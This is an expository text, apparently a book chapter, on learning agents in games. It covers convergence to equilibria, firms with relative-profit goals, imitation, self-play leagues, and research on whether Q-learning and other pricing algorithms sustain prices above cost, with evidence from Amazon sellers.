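This works for any smooth penalty if the game has a unique equilibrium, the rotation condition holds throughout a region containing that equilibrium, and play starts close enough to it. If the condition fails at the equilibrium, then for at least one penalty no step size helps once β is small enough.

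They also proved that an equilibrium in such a region is collectively rational in the limited sense that no small joint change would make every agent better off, ignoring the parts of each agent's payoff that its own action can't affect. The equilibrium of matching pennies meets this condition, since one player's gain is the other's loss. The condition fails for the two colleagues who each gain $3 from lunching at the same café. If both choose a café by tossing a coin, that is an equilibrium worth $1.50 each, but they could earn $3 each by agreeing on one. Learners tend to drift away from the coin-tossing equilibrium and are better off for it, so failure to settle at a mixed equilibrium isn't always a fault. When the agents are sellers, an outcome that no joint change could improve for them may be bad for buyers. The theorem also doesn't cover equilibria in which each agent has a single clearly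 best action. Learners can settle at these even when all of them would prefer another outcome, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

The higher-order rules of Toonsi and Shamma can also reach mixed equilibria outside this class. An agent using one reacts to its payoffs plus a correction computed from extra internal variables. Optimistic steps are about the simplest example, with the previous feedback as the extra variable. The correction is zero at an equilibrium, so unlike regularisation it does not move the rest point. The approach works even when agents see only the payoff of the action they took in each round.

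But the correction has to suit the game. One higher-order rule that repeatedly adds up past payoffs still can't converge to mixed equilibria. Toonsi and Shamma's paired games differ in who plays against whom, and no single rule can handle both games in a pair. A rule tuned for one network of competitors may therefore fail when the network changes.

### When only one agent changes its rule

Most of these guarantees assume that every agent adopts the change. Each agent must meet the exploration threshold of Hussain and colleagues, although a more detailed version lets agents with fewer neighbours explore less. In So and Ma's method, agents can use different penalties, but each must have one. Proportional response converges if all the firms use it. A company can usually choose only its own program, so it matters what one agent can achieve alone.

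The table shows the calculated distance from equilibrium in the x·y game after 1,000 rounds with a step size of 0.1, as a multiple of the starting distance.

| Change to the rule | Both agents adopt it | Only A adopts it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 145 | 145 |
| Pull of strength 0.1 | 0.007 | About 1 |
| Pull of strength 0.2 | Below 0.000001 | 0.007 |
| Extragradient | 0.007 | About 1 |
| Optimistic | 0.006 | About 1.05 |
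| Optimistic, with the forecast change doubled | Below 0.000001 | 0.007 |

A pull on only one agent can stabilise the pair if it is strong enough. If only A is pulled, the squared distance changes by a factor of about 1 − ημ + η² per round, so μ must be larger than the step size η, whereas half of that is enough when both agents are pulled. If only A anticipates correctly, the effect is the same as if A moved second in each round, and the agents circle forever. If only A is optimistic, the pair drifts outwards by about 5% in 1,000 rounds.

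A penalty on A can also shift where B settles instead of where A does. If only A has a penalty, with a strength of 0.2 and a default of 1, the pair settles at x = 0 and y = 0.2. A could then gain by lowering x, but its penalty keeps it from doing so.

In the $1 market, one price-following firm is enough for play to settle. Suppose two firms with ample budgets both follow the price, and one switches to best-responding. It cuts its spending from 50 cents to about 21 and makes a profit of almost 9 cents in that round. The other firm now has a larger share of the revenue and spends all of it, so the best-responding firm cuts back further. Play settles with the price follower holding the whole market and neither firm making a profit.

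With more agents, changing one agent's rule may not be enough to make them settle. The four Cournot firms overshoot when they all best-respond. If one of them instead moves only part of the way to its best response each round, the market stays unstable, however small its steps. Even if that firm never changed its output, the other three would behave like a three-firm market, which oscillates forever. If two of the four move halfway to their best responses, deviations shrink by at least 7% a round and all four firms settle, including the two that did not change their rules.

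## What changes when an agent's goal is to beat its rival?

Most of the agents so far have only tried to earn as much as possible, but an agent can also want its rival to do badly. A simple way to model this is to subtract part of the rival's profit from the agent's own:

payoff = own profit − θ × rival's profit.

The weight θ is zero for an ordinary profit maximiser. At θ = 1, the agent maximises only its lead over the rival, as the mug seller did when it cut its price to $3. At θ = −1, it maximises the two firms' joint profit. Matsumura, Matsushima and Cato (2009), in *Relative Performance and R&D Competition*, use θ to measure how fierce competition is. They note that companies often judge managers partly by comparing them with others, which gives those managers a positive θ.

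### Two firms that watch each other's profit

Suppose two firms produce q1 and q2, the price is a − q1 − q2, and each unit costs c to make. Firm 1's payoff is then

(a − c − q1 − q2)·(q1 − θ·q2),

and its best response is

q1 = (a − c − (1 − θ)·q2)/2.

When firm 2 produces one more unit, firm 1's best response changes by −(1 − θ)/2. In equilibrium, each firm produces (a − c)/(3 − θ).

Suppose the two spring owners face a price of $24 minus the total number of litres they sell, and each litre costs $12 to bottle. The gap a − c is 12, as in the earlier examples, so ordinary owners still sell 4 litres each.

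| θ | Litres each | Price | Profit each | Slope of best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | $18 | $18 | −1 |
| 0 | 4 | $16 | $16 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | $14.40 | $11.52 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 6 | $12 | $0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 8 | $8 | −$32 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 12 | $0 | −$144 | 0.5 |

As θ rises from −1 to 1, play settles faster and the owners earn less. At θ = −1, owners maximise their joint profit and may never settle. For example, if both sell 2 litres, each then tries to fill the whole gap alone and sells 4, and in the next round both go back to 2. At θ = 1, owners care only about their lead, and they reach equilibrium in a single round and make no profit.

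The slope is zero at θ = 1 because the lead splits into two separate parts:

(12 − q1 − q2)·(q1 − q2) = (12·q1 − q1²) − (12·q2 − q2²).

Firm 1 controls only the first bracket, which is largest at 6 litres whatever firm 2 does. The mug seller's lead-maximising price was always $3 because of the same cancellation.

Above θ = 1, the price is below cost. At θ = 1.5 each owner loses $32, but its payoff is −32 + 1.5 × 32, or 16, because the rival's loss counts for more than its own. Each owner's best response also rises with the rival's output when θ is above 1. At θ = 3 the slope of that response reaches 1, and each owner wants to sell 6 litres more than the other just did. The formula then gives no equilibrium, and outputs keep growing. Economists usually exclude these cases. Matsumura and colleagues keep the weight below 1, and Matsumura and Okamura (2009), in *Competition and Privatization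 Policy*, rule out prices below marginal cost by assumption.

In practice the escalation would stop once the price reached zero, because selling more would no longer hurt the rival. The equilibrium price reaches zero at θ = 1 + 2c/a, which is 2 in the example and always below 3 because c is less than a. If θ is 3 and the owners take turns, starting from 4 litres each, they settle at 10 and 14 litres, losing $120 and $168 a round. If they move at the same time, both alternate between 10 and 14 litres forever.

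A relative goal also makes gradient steps more stable, up to a point. The largest safe step size for the spring owners is two thirds at θ = 0, 1 at θ = 1, and two thirds again at θ = 2. *Complexity and chaos control in a Cournot duopoly model* (2023) finds that when firms maximise relative profit, output easily becomes chaotic if one or both firms adjust it too quickly. *Dynamics of a Cournot duopoly game with bounded rationality* (Elsadany, 2017) describes two routes to chaos in a similar model with cost externalities.

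### Different goods and more firms

Rivalry costs the mug sellers less. With weight θ, A's best response is 3 + (1 − θ)·b/4, where b is B's price, and the equilibrium price is 12/(3 + θ). At θ = 1, each seller charges $3 and earns $27 a day instead of $32. They still make a profit because the mugs differ, so a lower price attracts only some of the other seller's customers.

Sellers who maximise their lead also reach the same outcome whether they choose prices or quantities. *Equivalence of Cournot and Bertrand Equilibria* proves this for two firms with differentiated goods and general demand and costs. Ordinary mug sellers end up with a price of $4 if they set prices, but $4.80 if they decide how many mugs to bring to market. Mug sellers who maximise their lead end up with a price of $3 either way.

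With more than two firms, a relative goal may not be enough to make play settle. Suppose n identical Cournot firms each try to beat their rivals' average profit. Matsumura and colleagues show that the equilibrium price then equals cost. The critical eigenvalue for simultaneous best responses is −(n − 2)/2, compared with −(n − 1)/2 for ordinary firms, so the relative goal stabilizes the market exactly as much as removing one firm would. With a − c = 12, four such firms each produce 3 units in equilibrium, but if they all start at 2, they alternate between 4 and 2 forever.

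### No room for agreement

Adding up the two agents' payoffs gives

(1 − θ) × (sum of their profits).

When θ is below 1, any deal that raises the agents' joint profit creates a gain they can share. At θ = 1, their objectives always sum to zero, so no deal can make both better off. If someone offered both spring owners $10 to sell less, neither would have a reason to accept, but each would pay $10 to make the other lose $11. When θ is above 1, the owners share an interest in making their joint profit as low as possible.

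Buyers may welcome this, since sellers can't form a cartel if no cartel price suits them both. Even a smaller weight on beating the rival should make collusion harder to sustain. Matsumura and Matsushima find in *Competitiveness and Stability of Collusive Behavior* that collusion becomes less stable as the weight on relative performance increases.

The argument applies to two agents. With three, two can still gain by cooperating against the third, even when all three payoffs add up to zero.

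### Why would anyone want such a goal?

A relative goal can raise an agent's own profit if its rival only maximises profit. Suppose spring owner A maximises its lead and B maximises its own profit. A sells 6 litres whatever B does, and B's best response is 3. The price is $15, so A earns $18 and B earns $9, compared with $16 each if both maximised their own profit. A gains because B responds to A's fixed output by selling less. If B adopts the same goal as A, both earn nothing, so each owner wants to be the only one with a relative goal.

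In the mug market, an agent earns less by trying to beat its rival, even when it is the only one doing so. If A charges $3, B lowers its own price to $3.75 instead of giving way, and A earns $29.25 instead of $32.

Selection can also favour rivalry when nobody has chosen it. *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (Schaffer, 1989) showed that when firms have market power, those that maximise profit aren't necessarily the most likely to survive. A firm may give up some profit but reduce its profit-maximising competitors' profits by more. Its own chance of survival falls, but it is still more likely to survive than they are. Economists had often argued instead that firms must behave roughly like profit maximisers, because those that don't will fail.

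If both spring owners sell 4 litres and A then raises its output to 6, A's profit falls from $16 to $12, while B's falls from $16 to $8. An owner who sells 6 litres always earns (6 − x)² dollars more than a rival who sells x, so it never earns less than its rival. An investor who keeps whichever firm earned more will therefore keep A. If survival instead depended on a fixed standard, such as earning $14 a round to repay a loan, both firms would fail.

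Rankings can select software in the same way. In Vending-Bench Arena, for example, language models run competing vending machines, and the ranking favours whichever agent ends up ahead.

### Copying whoever earns most

Imitation can produce the same outcome as a relative goal. Vega Redondo (1996), in *The evolution of walrasian behavior*, studied firms that choose quantities, tend to copy successful behaviour and occasionally experiment. In the long run they all produce the competitive output, at which price equals marginal cost.

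Both spring owners start at 4 litres and earn $16 each. One tries 5 litres and earns $15, but the other now earns only $12 and copies it. Both then earn $10. Next, one tries 6 litres and earns $6 while the other earns $5, so the other copies again and profits fall to zero. The process stops there because nobody copies a further change. An owner who tries 7 litres loses $7 while the other loses $6, and one who tries 5 earns $5 while the other earns $6.

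All firms receive the same price, so the largest producer makes the most money whenever the price is above cost. The imitators overlook that their own expansion lowers the price. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extended the result to other games, including contests for a prize and the use of shared resources. Schipper also points out that convergence is fairly fast, since one suitable experiment is enough to start the move to the competitive outcome, but no single experiment can undo it.

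This prediction depends on firms having equal costs. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007) point out in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* that a firm with slightly lower fixed costs can remain the most profitable after a small change in output, so the others copy it whether it raises or lowers output. If the available outputs are close enough together, the firms will then spend some of their time at every output level they could share. In simulations with frequent experimentation, this raised profits by more than 35%.

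People did not behave this way in the laboratory. Apesteguia and colleagues had 15 groups of three students play 60 rounds without knowing how their payoffs were calculated. Outputs of 20 each would have maximised joint profit, the Nash equilibrium was 30 each, and the competitive output was 40 each. In eight of the groups, one player received a fixed bonus every round, equivalent to a cost advantage. Average output was 34.7 in those groups and 34.1 in the others. In both sets of groups, profits excluding the bonus were about 40% below the Nash level.

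Sixty rounds may have been too few. In *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2013), groups of two or three people had similar information but played 1,200 rounds of four seconds each. Play was highly competitive within the first 50 rounds. Outputs then fell, often reaching the Nash level after about 100 rounds, and kept falling. Pairs ended up close to the outputs that maximised joint profit, and groups of three moved a good part of the way towards them. The players seem to have stopped copying the most profitable rival and instead matched the others' outputs. They also seem to have kept changing their own output in the same direction while profits rose, and reversed when profits fell. A program that only imitates can't make this switch, so the early rounds may be a better guide to how it would behave.

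### Can anyone exploit an imitator?

An imitator earns nothing in the spring example, but its rival doesn't do any better. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper studied whether a rival can do better than an imitator in *Unbeatable Imitation* (2010), after an earlier experiment in which people played a Cournot game against computer programs. On average, people easily beat every program except the one that copied the more successful player.

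The researchers studied symmetric two-player games, in which both players have the same actions and payoffs. The imitator copies its opponent's last action only if the opponent earned strictly more. The opponent knows this rule, plans infinitely far ahead and tries to build the largest possible total lead, so if it can't get far ahead of the imitator, no other opponent can.

In many economic games, the total lead an imitator's opponent can build over infinitely many rounds never exceeds the largest lead possible in a single round. Linear Cournot competition is one of them, because the lead is the sum of two parts that each depend on only one player's output. If the imitator starts at 4 litres, the opponent can jump to 6 and gain a lead of $4. Moving to 5 first would gain $3, and then moving to 6 would gain another $1, for the same total. Once the imitator has copied the move to 6, the opponent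 can't gain any more. The same bound holds for price competition between differentiated goods, and for every symmetric game with two actions, since two actions can't each beat the other.

The exceptions are games that resemble rock-paper-scissors. Duersch and colleagues proved that, in games with finitely many actions, an opponent can build an unlimited lead over an imitator exactly when the game contains a set of actions in which every action loses to another in the set. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows that the imitator will copy its last move can win every round by playing paper against rock, then scissors against paper, then rock against scissors.

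The guarantee can also fail with three players. In one example, the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 10 to produce. Two opponents sell 22.5 units each while the imitator sells nothing, so the imitator copies them. In the next round, one opponent sells 68 units and the other sells nothing. The price falls just below cost, so selling nothing is now the most successful action. The imitator copies that, leaving the market to the two opponents, who split the monopoly profit and then repeat the cycle.

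Even how an imitator handles ties can matter. Suppose two sellers offer identical goods and the imitator charges exactly its cost. An opponent who charges more sells nothing, so the two tie at zero profit. If the imitator copied its opponent after a tie, it would raise its price. The opponent could then undercut it step by step until the price was back down to cost, and start again.

### Training against oneself

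Developers have trained many game-playing programs by self-play, in which a program plays against copies or earlier versions of itself. A program rewarded for winning has a purely relative goal. Self-play works well if strategies can be ranked, so that a version that beats the latest one also beats all earlier ones. But in rock-paper-scissors, a program trained to beat its latest version goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version wins every game against the one before it, so a chart of those wins would look like steady progress, although the fourth version is identical to the first. Learning algorithms that change a strategy in small steps can also circle in zero-sum games.

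A common remedy is to keep a league of past versions and train each new one against all of them. In the simplest form, a kind of fictitious play, each new version is a best response to the average of all earlier ones. Starting from rock, and keeping the current choice in a tie, the next three versions play paper, the following six play scissors, and the nine after that play rock. The program still cycles, but more and more slowly. After 109 versions, the league is 26% rock, 33% paper and 41% scissors. If a win scores one point and a loss minus one, the best possible opponent would average only about 0.08 points per game against a randomly chosen member of the league, but would win every game against the latest version, which always plays scissors. The developer should therefore use a random mixture of the whole league, or train a single program to imitate that mixture.

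DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, used a more elaborate league. Its main agents played more often against the past versions that were hardest to beat. The league also included separate agents trained only to find the main agents' weaknesses. But a league can protect a program only against the kinds of strategy its members have discovered.

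If a program in the spring owners' market aims to maximise its lead over its rival, selling 6 litres is the best response to any past version of itself. Self-play therefore settles after one generation, and the owners would not need a league. The resulting program earns $18 a round against an ordinary profit maximiser and nothing against a copy of itself.

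## Where does a price war between learning algorithms end?

When sellers offer identical goods, undercutting can leave them with no profit, even if each only wants to maximise its own profit and doesn't care about beating the others. In some price wars, prices jump back up and the undercutting starts again. In others, prices settle well above cost. Learning algorithms have produced all three outcomes in simulations, and researchers still disagree about why.

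### Why undercutting stops near cost

Suppose two sellers have no costs and choose whole-dollar prices from $0 to $6. Buyers all go to the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal, and at a price of p dollars they buy 6 − p units a day in total. A seller that serves the whole market earns $5 a day at a price of $1, $8 at $2 and $9 at the monopoly price of $3.

If both sellers charge $3, each earns $4.50, and a seller that cuts to $2 earns $8. If both charge $2, each earns $4, and a seller that cuts to $1 earns $5. If both charge $1, each earns $2.50, and a cut to $0 earns nothing, so the undercutting stops at $1, one price step above cost. Both charging $0 is also an equilibrium, because a seller that raises its price alone sells nothing.

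Smaller price steps don't change the argument. When the price is two or more steps above cost, a seller that cuts its price by one step gives up at most half of its profit margin and more than doubles its sales, so the cut raises its profit. If each unit costs the sellers $5 and prices move in one-cent steps, they end up charging $5.01 or $5.00.

All of this assumes that a seller looks only one round ahead. A seller that expects its rival to respond to a price cut may prefer not to make one.

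### Cycles when sellers take turns

In *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II*, Maskin and Tirole (1988) studied sellers who do look ahead. Two sellers take turns setting prices, each price lasts two rounds, and a seller's reply depends only on its rival's current price. One of their examples is the market above in different units. It has at least two equilibria, and the table gives the replies in each. The percentages are for sellers who value future profit almost as much as present profit.

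| Rival's price | Reply in the steady-price equilibrium | Reply in the cycling equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | $3 | $4 |
| $5 | $3 | $4 |
| $4 | $3 | $3 |
| $3 | $3 | $2 |
| $2 | $1 | $1 |
| $1 | $1 (43%) or $3 (57%) | $0 |
| $0 | $3 | $0 (30%) or $5 (70%) |

In the steady-price equilibrium, each seller charges $3 and earns $4.50 a round. A seller that cuts to $2 earns $8 in the first round, but its rival then drops to $1 and takes all the customers. The first seller can then return to $3, but it sells nothing for another round until the rival follows. Over the three rounds it earns $8, compared with $13.50 if it had stayed at $3.

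The cycling equilibrium is an Edgeworth cycle, named after Francis Edgeworth, who in 1925 described such price wars among firms with limited capacity. Maskin and Tirole showed that the cycle can occur without capacity limits. Suppose A raises its price to $5. B then goes to $4, A to $3, B to $2, A to $1 and B to $0. At that point neither earns anything, and one of them has to raise its price again.

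Both sellers want the price to go back up, but each would rather the other jumped first. On the way down, A earned $14 ($9 and $5) and B earned $16 ($8 twice), so the seller that jumps first gets $2 less from the next price war. Economists call this standoff a war of attrition. In equilibrium, each seller jumps with a probability of 70% on each of its turns, which leaves its rival indifferent between jumping and waiting.

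Over many cycles, each seller earns an average of about $2.33 a round, roughly half of what it would earn at a steady $3. Because the price steps here are coarse, this is slightly less than the $2.50 each would earn if both charged $1. With fine steps, the cycle would earn more than charging one step above cost, which would yield almost no profit. Maskin and Tirole proved that when sellers are patient and price steps are fine, the two together earn at least four sevenths of the monopoly profit at a steady price and at least half in a symmetric cycle.

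The market doesn't determine which equilibrium the sellers will play. A seller that expects to be undercut does best to undercut first, so sellers that expect undercutting bring it about. Maskin and Tirole argue that sellers who could renegotiate during a price war would settle on the monopoly price, since any other equilibrium would leave them both worse off. Learning algorithms don't negotiate, and they don't start out with the replies in either column, so researchers have had to run the algorithms to see what they learn.

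### What Q-learners did

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pairs of Q-learners set prices simultaneously. The sellers' goods differed in the main experiments, so the competitive price of 1.47 was above the unit cost of 1. The monopoly price was 1.93. Each learner chose among 15 prices from about 1.43 to 1.97 and remembered both sellers' prices from the previous round. It kept 3,375 estimates, one for each of the 15 possible replies to each of the 225 possible pairs of past prices.

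After each round, a learner updates only the estimate for the reply it has just tried:

new estimate = (1 − α)·old estimate + α·(profit + δ·best estimate in the new situation).

The learning rate α sets how much weight new experience gets, and δ (0.95) sets how much the next round counts compared with this one. In round t, a learner has probability e^(−βt) of ignoring its estimates and picking a price at random. In the main setting β was four millionths, so after half a million rounds each learner was still choosing at random about once every seven rounds.

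The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of α and β. They counted a session as settled when neither learner's preferred replies had changed for 100,000 rounds. Nearly all sessions settled, after between about 400,000 and several million rounds. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% the monopoly profit, the learners' profits ended up between 70% and 90%, depending on the combination.

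In the main setting, the average was 85%. Prices were constant in 64% of sessions and cycled in the rest, mostly between two prices. Calvano and colleagues think these short cycles may approximate a price that was not among the 15.

To find out why the learners did not undercut each other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other then cut its price too, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. For example, if both had been charging 1.78, the second learner cut its price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. The forced cut lowered the first learner's discounted profit in more than 95% of cases. After small cuts, both prices fell further before recovering. The researchers consider this a sign of punishment, since a system that merely drifted back to its rest point would not first move further from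 it.

High profits also depended on foresight and memory, as expected if punishment sustains them. When δ was 0.35, so that the next round mattered little, the gain fell from 85% to 16%, and learners without memory gained only modestly. Other changes reduced the gain less. It was 64% with three sellers, 56% with four, and 71% when one seller's cost was a quarter of the other's. It stayed above 77% when the goods were identical, even though sellers competing for only one round would be expected to undercut each other until the price was near cost.

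Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, had Q-learning algorithms take turns setting prices, as in Maskin and Tirole's model. When the algorithms had few prices to choose from, they often settled on a steady high price, which they sustained by cutting their own prices to punish undercutting. With more prices, they increasingly ended up in Edgeworth cycles, with average prices above the competitive level. These cycles were generally not equilibria, so at least one algorithm could have earned more by responding differently to its rival's prices.

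A learner that responds only to its rival's current price needs 225 estimates for 15 prices, a fifteenth as many as Calvano's learners needed. Klein considers it unlikely that competing programs update at the same time. Calvano and colleagues object that software can change a price quickly, so a model that commits a seller to its price for two rounds may make coordination artificially easy.

Klein's steady prices and cycles also depend on a predictable market. *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence* extends his model to include uncertainty. In the extended model, price wars become the only pattern once uncertainty is large enough, although the algorithms still earn more than the competitive profit.

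### Punishment or a failure to learn?

Economists usually reserve "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding restraint and punishing price cuts. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) recounts a distinction between this genuine collusion and a spurious kind, in which algorithms fail to discover that undercutting would be profitable. Buyers pay too much in both cases, but a firm will probably replace a program that misses easy profits and has no reason to replace one that is already playing a best response.

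Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, question the evidence for punishment. They reduced the model to two prices to list every strategy, and found that many of the high prices did not come from collusive equilibria. They also showed that strategies without punishment can produce the same fall and recovery in prices after a forced cut. This weakens the inference of punishment from the price path, but not Calvano and colleagues' separate finding that about half the sessions in their main setting ended with each learner playing a best response to the other.

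The updating formula offers another explanation. Suppose the sellers in the whole-dollar market use learners without memory. Each learned to rate a price of $1 highly by earning $5 with it while the other still charged $2. Once both charge $1, that estimate falls towards $2.50. If both still estimate, from an earlier spell at $3, that this price earns $4, and they switch to it in the same round, they find that it earns $4.50 and stay for a while. They have returned to the monopoly price because of an outdated estimate, without either threatening the other.

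Learners that also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged would not do this. While its rival charged $1, each would learn that $3 earned nothing. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes simulations by Asker and colleagues in which high prices resulted from updating one estimate at a time. It also describes a proof that updating all the estimates together prevents high prices. But to update them all, a seller has to know what its other prices would have earned, which requires some knowledge of demand.

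The outcome also depends on how the algorithms explore. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, report that Q-learners which keep exploring enough show no collusion in experiments by Abada and colleagues. High prices can still arise when two learners explore in step. The survey describes simulations by Hansen and colleagues with two copies of the UCB algorithm. When sales data contain little noise, both copies rate the same price as the most promising and try it at the same time. One rarely undercuts the other, so they never learn that undercutting is profitable.

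Firms choose the settings of their algorithms. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) found that cycles appear only for some combinations of learning parameters, and that designers who each tune their program for its own payoff would not choose those combinations. It suggests that cycles with high average prices could be evidence that designers have coordinated their settings. This seems a large inference to draw from a model of traffic. Firms that buy the same software or keep its default settings will also have matching parameters without any agreement.

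Competition authorities usually look for an agreement between sellers. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that this approach fails when ordinary learning algorithms raise prices without any agreement.

### Price jumps without threats

In *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, Cho and Williams (2024) model sellers that care only about their current profit, so punishment is impossible. Prices still jump to the monopoly level from time to time, then fall back as the sellers undercut each other.

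Their demand formula is the one the mug sellers face, so the competitive price is $4 and joint profit is highest at $6. Each seller uses sales data to estimate how its rival's price depends on its own:

rival's price = f + r·own price.

A seller that believes this earns the most by charging

(12 + f) / (2·(2 − r)).

If the algorithm assumes its rival will ignore its price changes, r is 0, f is 4, and it charges $4. If it assumes its rival will match half of any change, r is 0.5, f is 2, and it charges about $4.67. If it assumes its rival will match any change dollar for dollar, r is 1, f is 0, and it charges $6.

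Neither seller actually reacts to the other within a round, and small independent shocks push their prices up and down. Occasionally the shocks move both prices in the same direction several times in a row. Each seller then estimates a higher r and raises its price. Because both do this at once, their prices rise together, which seems to confirm the estimates and leads to further increases. Near $6 neither seller has reason to go higher, so the prices stop rising together. The independent shocks then gradually lower the estimates of r, and prices return to $4.

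Cho and Williams proved that $4 is the only stable rest point. As the step size of the learning rule shrinks towards zero, the probability that prices are near $4 approaches 1. But real programs use step sizes above zero, and in a simulation with a step size of 0.01, the jumps kept recurring and raised average prices and profits. A standard convergence proof would give the correct long-run price but leave out these jumps, which are the most important feature of this market.

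The jumps occur only when sellers allow for the possibility that a rival will react to their prices, not when they treat the rival's price as a constant. When Cho and Williams let each seller weight the two views by how well they fit the data, the weight on the view that allows for a reaction approaches one. The jumps also disappear as the number of sellers grows.

The resulting prices look much like those of a cartel that breaks down and recovers. Cho and Williams conclude that joint price increases prove nothing about collusion unless an investigator also knows how the algorithms work.

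### Two kinds of regret

A no-regret guarantee, which only measures an agent against its best single fixed action, leaves room for high prices.

Suppose two sellers with no costs compete for one customer each day. The customer will pay up to $8 and buys from the cheaper seller, choosing at random if their prices are equal. Both sellers charge $8 on the first day, $4 on the second and $2 on the third and fourth, then start again. The average price is $4, so each seller earns an average of $2 a day.

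Neither algorithm has any regret, meaning that no fixed price would have earned it more. Always charging $7.99 would have made a sale every fourth day, always charging $3.99 every second day, and always charging $1.99 every day. Each of these averages just under $2 a day, and every other fixed price does worse. So two algorithms can meet the no-regret guarantee perfectly while customers pay $4 for something that costs nothing to make.

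Swap regret, a stricter measure, is calculated for each price separately, as the amount the seller would have gained by charging some other price every time it charged that one. On the days when both charged $8, each seller earned $4 on average and would have earned almost twice that by charging $7.99. That is a swap regret of about $1 a day.

If both sellers' swap regret shrinks to zero, prices end up at most one or two steps above cost in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The limit is one step if buyers buy more at a lower price, as in the whole-dollar market, and two steps if they don't, as with the daily customer. The argument for this starts by supposing that the highest price either seller keeps charging is above the limit.

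- If the rival often charges the same price in those rounds, the seller would have gained by charging one step less, because the extra sales would have outweighed the lower price.
- If the rival is always cheaper but above cost at least some of the time, the seller sells nothing in those rounds. It would have gained by coming down to a price the rival charges there.
- If the rival always charges cost in those rounds, it is the rival that has swap regret, since it could have charged one step more and made a profit.

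The first argument fails at the limit, because a price cut there no longer raises profit. If both sellers charge the daily customer $0.02, each earns an average of one cent a day, and a seller that cut its price to $0.01 would still earn one cent. In the whole-dollar market, a seller that cut its price from $1 to $0 would earn nothing.

The result requires both sellers to have low swap regret. If one of them charged $8 every day out of habit, the other would do best by charging $7.99, and the customer would pay almost the maximum. The result also requires identical goods, and it doesn't limit how long prices can take to fall.

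The weaker guarantee allows high prices but doesn't make them likely. In the 2026 comparison of standard learning algorithms with language models, most of the standard algorithms set prices close to cost.

### When settling takes a million rounds

Calvano and colleagues' learners took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle at the midpoint of the settings tried. If prices changed every ten minutes, that would take 16 years, and the products, the customers and probably the software would change in that time. At one round per second, it would take ten days. Calvano and colleagues mention financial markets as having short enough rounds, though their model does not describe such markets. They also note that profits begin to rise well before the learners settle.

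These time spans don't fit the objective that the learners are supposed to maximise. With δ at 0.95, the rounds after the hundredth make up only 0.6% of a seller's discounted profit, and a high price in round 850,000 is worth practically nothing to it. If a round lasts ten minutes, the seller values profit just over two hours away at half of profit now. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* therefore concludes that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's objective. A firm might treat δ as a technical setting and still care about later years, but it would first have to go through a long period of largely random prices.

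Firms could avoid this cost by training their programs in a simulation. Calvano and colleagues tested how well such training carries over by pairing each trained learner with a new partner. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. It then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. But the new partners had trained in the same market. According to den Boer and colleagues, Eschenbaum and colleagues found that collusion breaks down when the market differs from the training environment.

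Faster algorithms might shorten the wait. Q-learning treats prices of 1.78 and 1.74 as unrelated, so it has to learn about each separately. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) used learners that exploit the similarity between neighbouring prices. In some runs, these learners reached high prices that were mutual best responses much sooner than those of Calvano and colleagues. They still could not learn to collude while their rivals were pricing at random, because random prices can't serve as punishment. However, Den Boer and colleagues cite work by Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov in which more sophisticated algorithms defected to competitive prices.

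Slow learning can also keep prices high. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) examines Q-learners that remember no past prices and therefore can't punish a rival for cutting its price. Their high prices are certain to collapse to the competitive level eventually, but can last a long time. The learners go through rounds of undercutting that look like Edgeworth cycles while their underlying estimates drift almost at random, and the high prices last until the estimates happen to drift far enough.

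## What have automated sellers and bidders done in real markets?

The Q-learners in the previous section needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. Most automated sellers that researchers have observed in real markets use much simpler software, which undercuts or matches a rival's price down to a minimum. The evidence comes mainly from Amazon, German petrol stations and auctions for advertisements next to search results. Researchers have often had to work out from prices alone which sellers use software.

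### Finding automated sellers on Amazon

Several sellers can offer the same product on one Amazon page, but most buyers never compare them. 82% of sales go through the "Buy Box", a panel showing the offer of one seller, whom Amazon chooses. Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, found that a low price is the most important factor in winning the Buy Box, although customer feedback also matters. Sellers therefore have a good reason to buy software that keeps their prices slightly below their rivals'.

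To find these sellers, the researchers recorded the prices of 1,641 best-selling products every 25 minutes for about three months in 2014 and six weeks in 2015. They compared each seller's price with the lowest price among the other sellers, the second-lowest price and Amazon's own price. They flagged a seller if its price had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of these three prices. They also required at least 20 price changes, because a seller that changes its price only twice might match a rival by luck.

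The test flagged 543 sellers. They made up 2.4% of all sellers in the data, but 38% of those that had changed the price of some product at least 20 times. With a minimum of ten changes instead of 20, the test would have flagged 918. The researchers had no list of actual software users to check the results against. Their test misses programs that set prices from sales or stock levels, and it may flag people who diligently copy a rival's prices by hand. Best-sellers also have more competing sellers than typical products do.

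Prices changed often, though rarely by the minute. In the six weeks of 2015, the Buy Box price changed more than 14 times for half the products and never for 13% of them. When the researchers checked five products every minute for three days, 40% of price changes came within a minute of the previous one. They attribute these rapid changes to delays in updating Amazon's servers. A new price can take 15 minutes to reach all of them, and the old one briefly reappears in the meantime. Counting every change as a seller's decision would therefore wrongly suggest a rapid price war.

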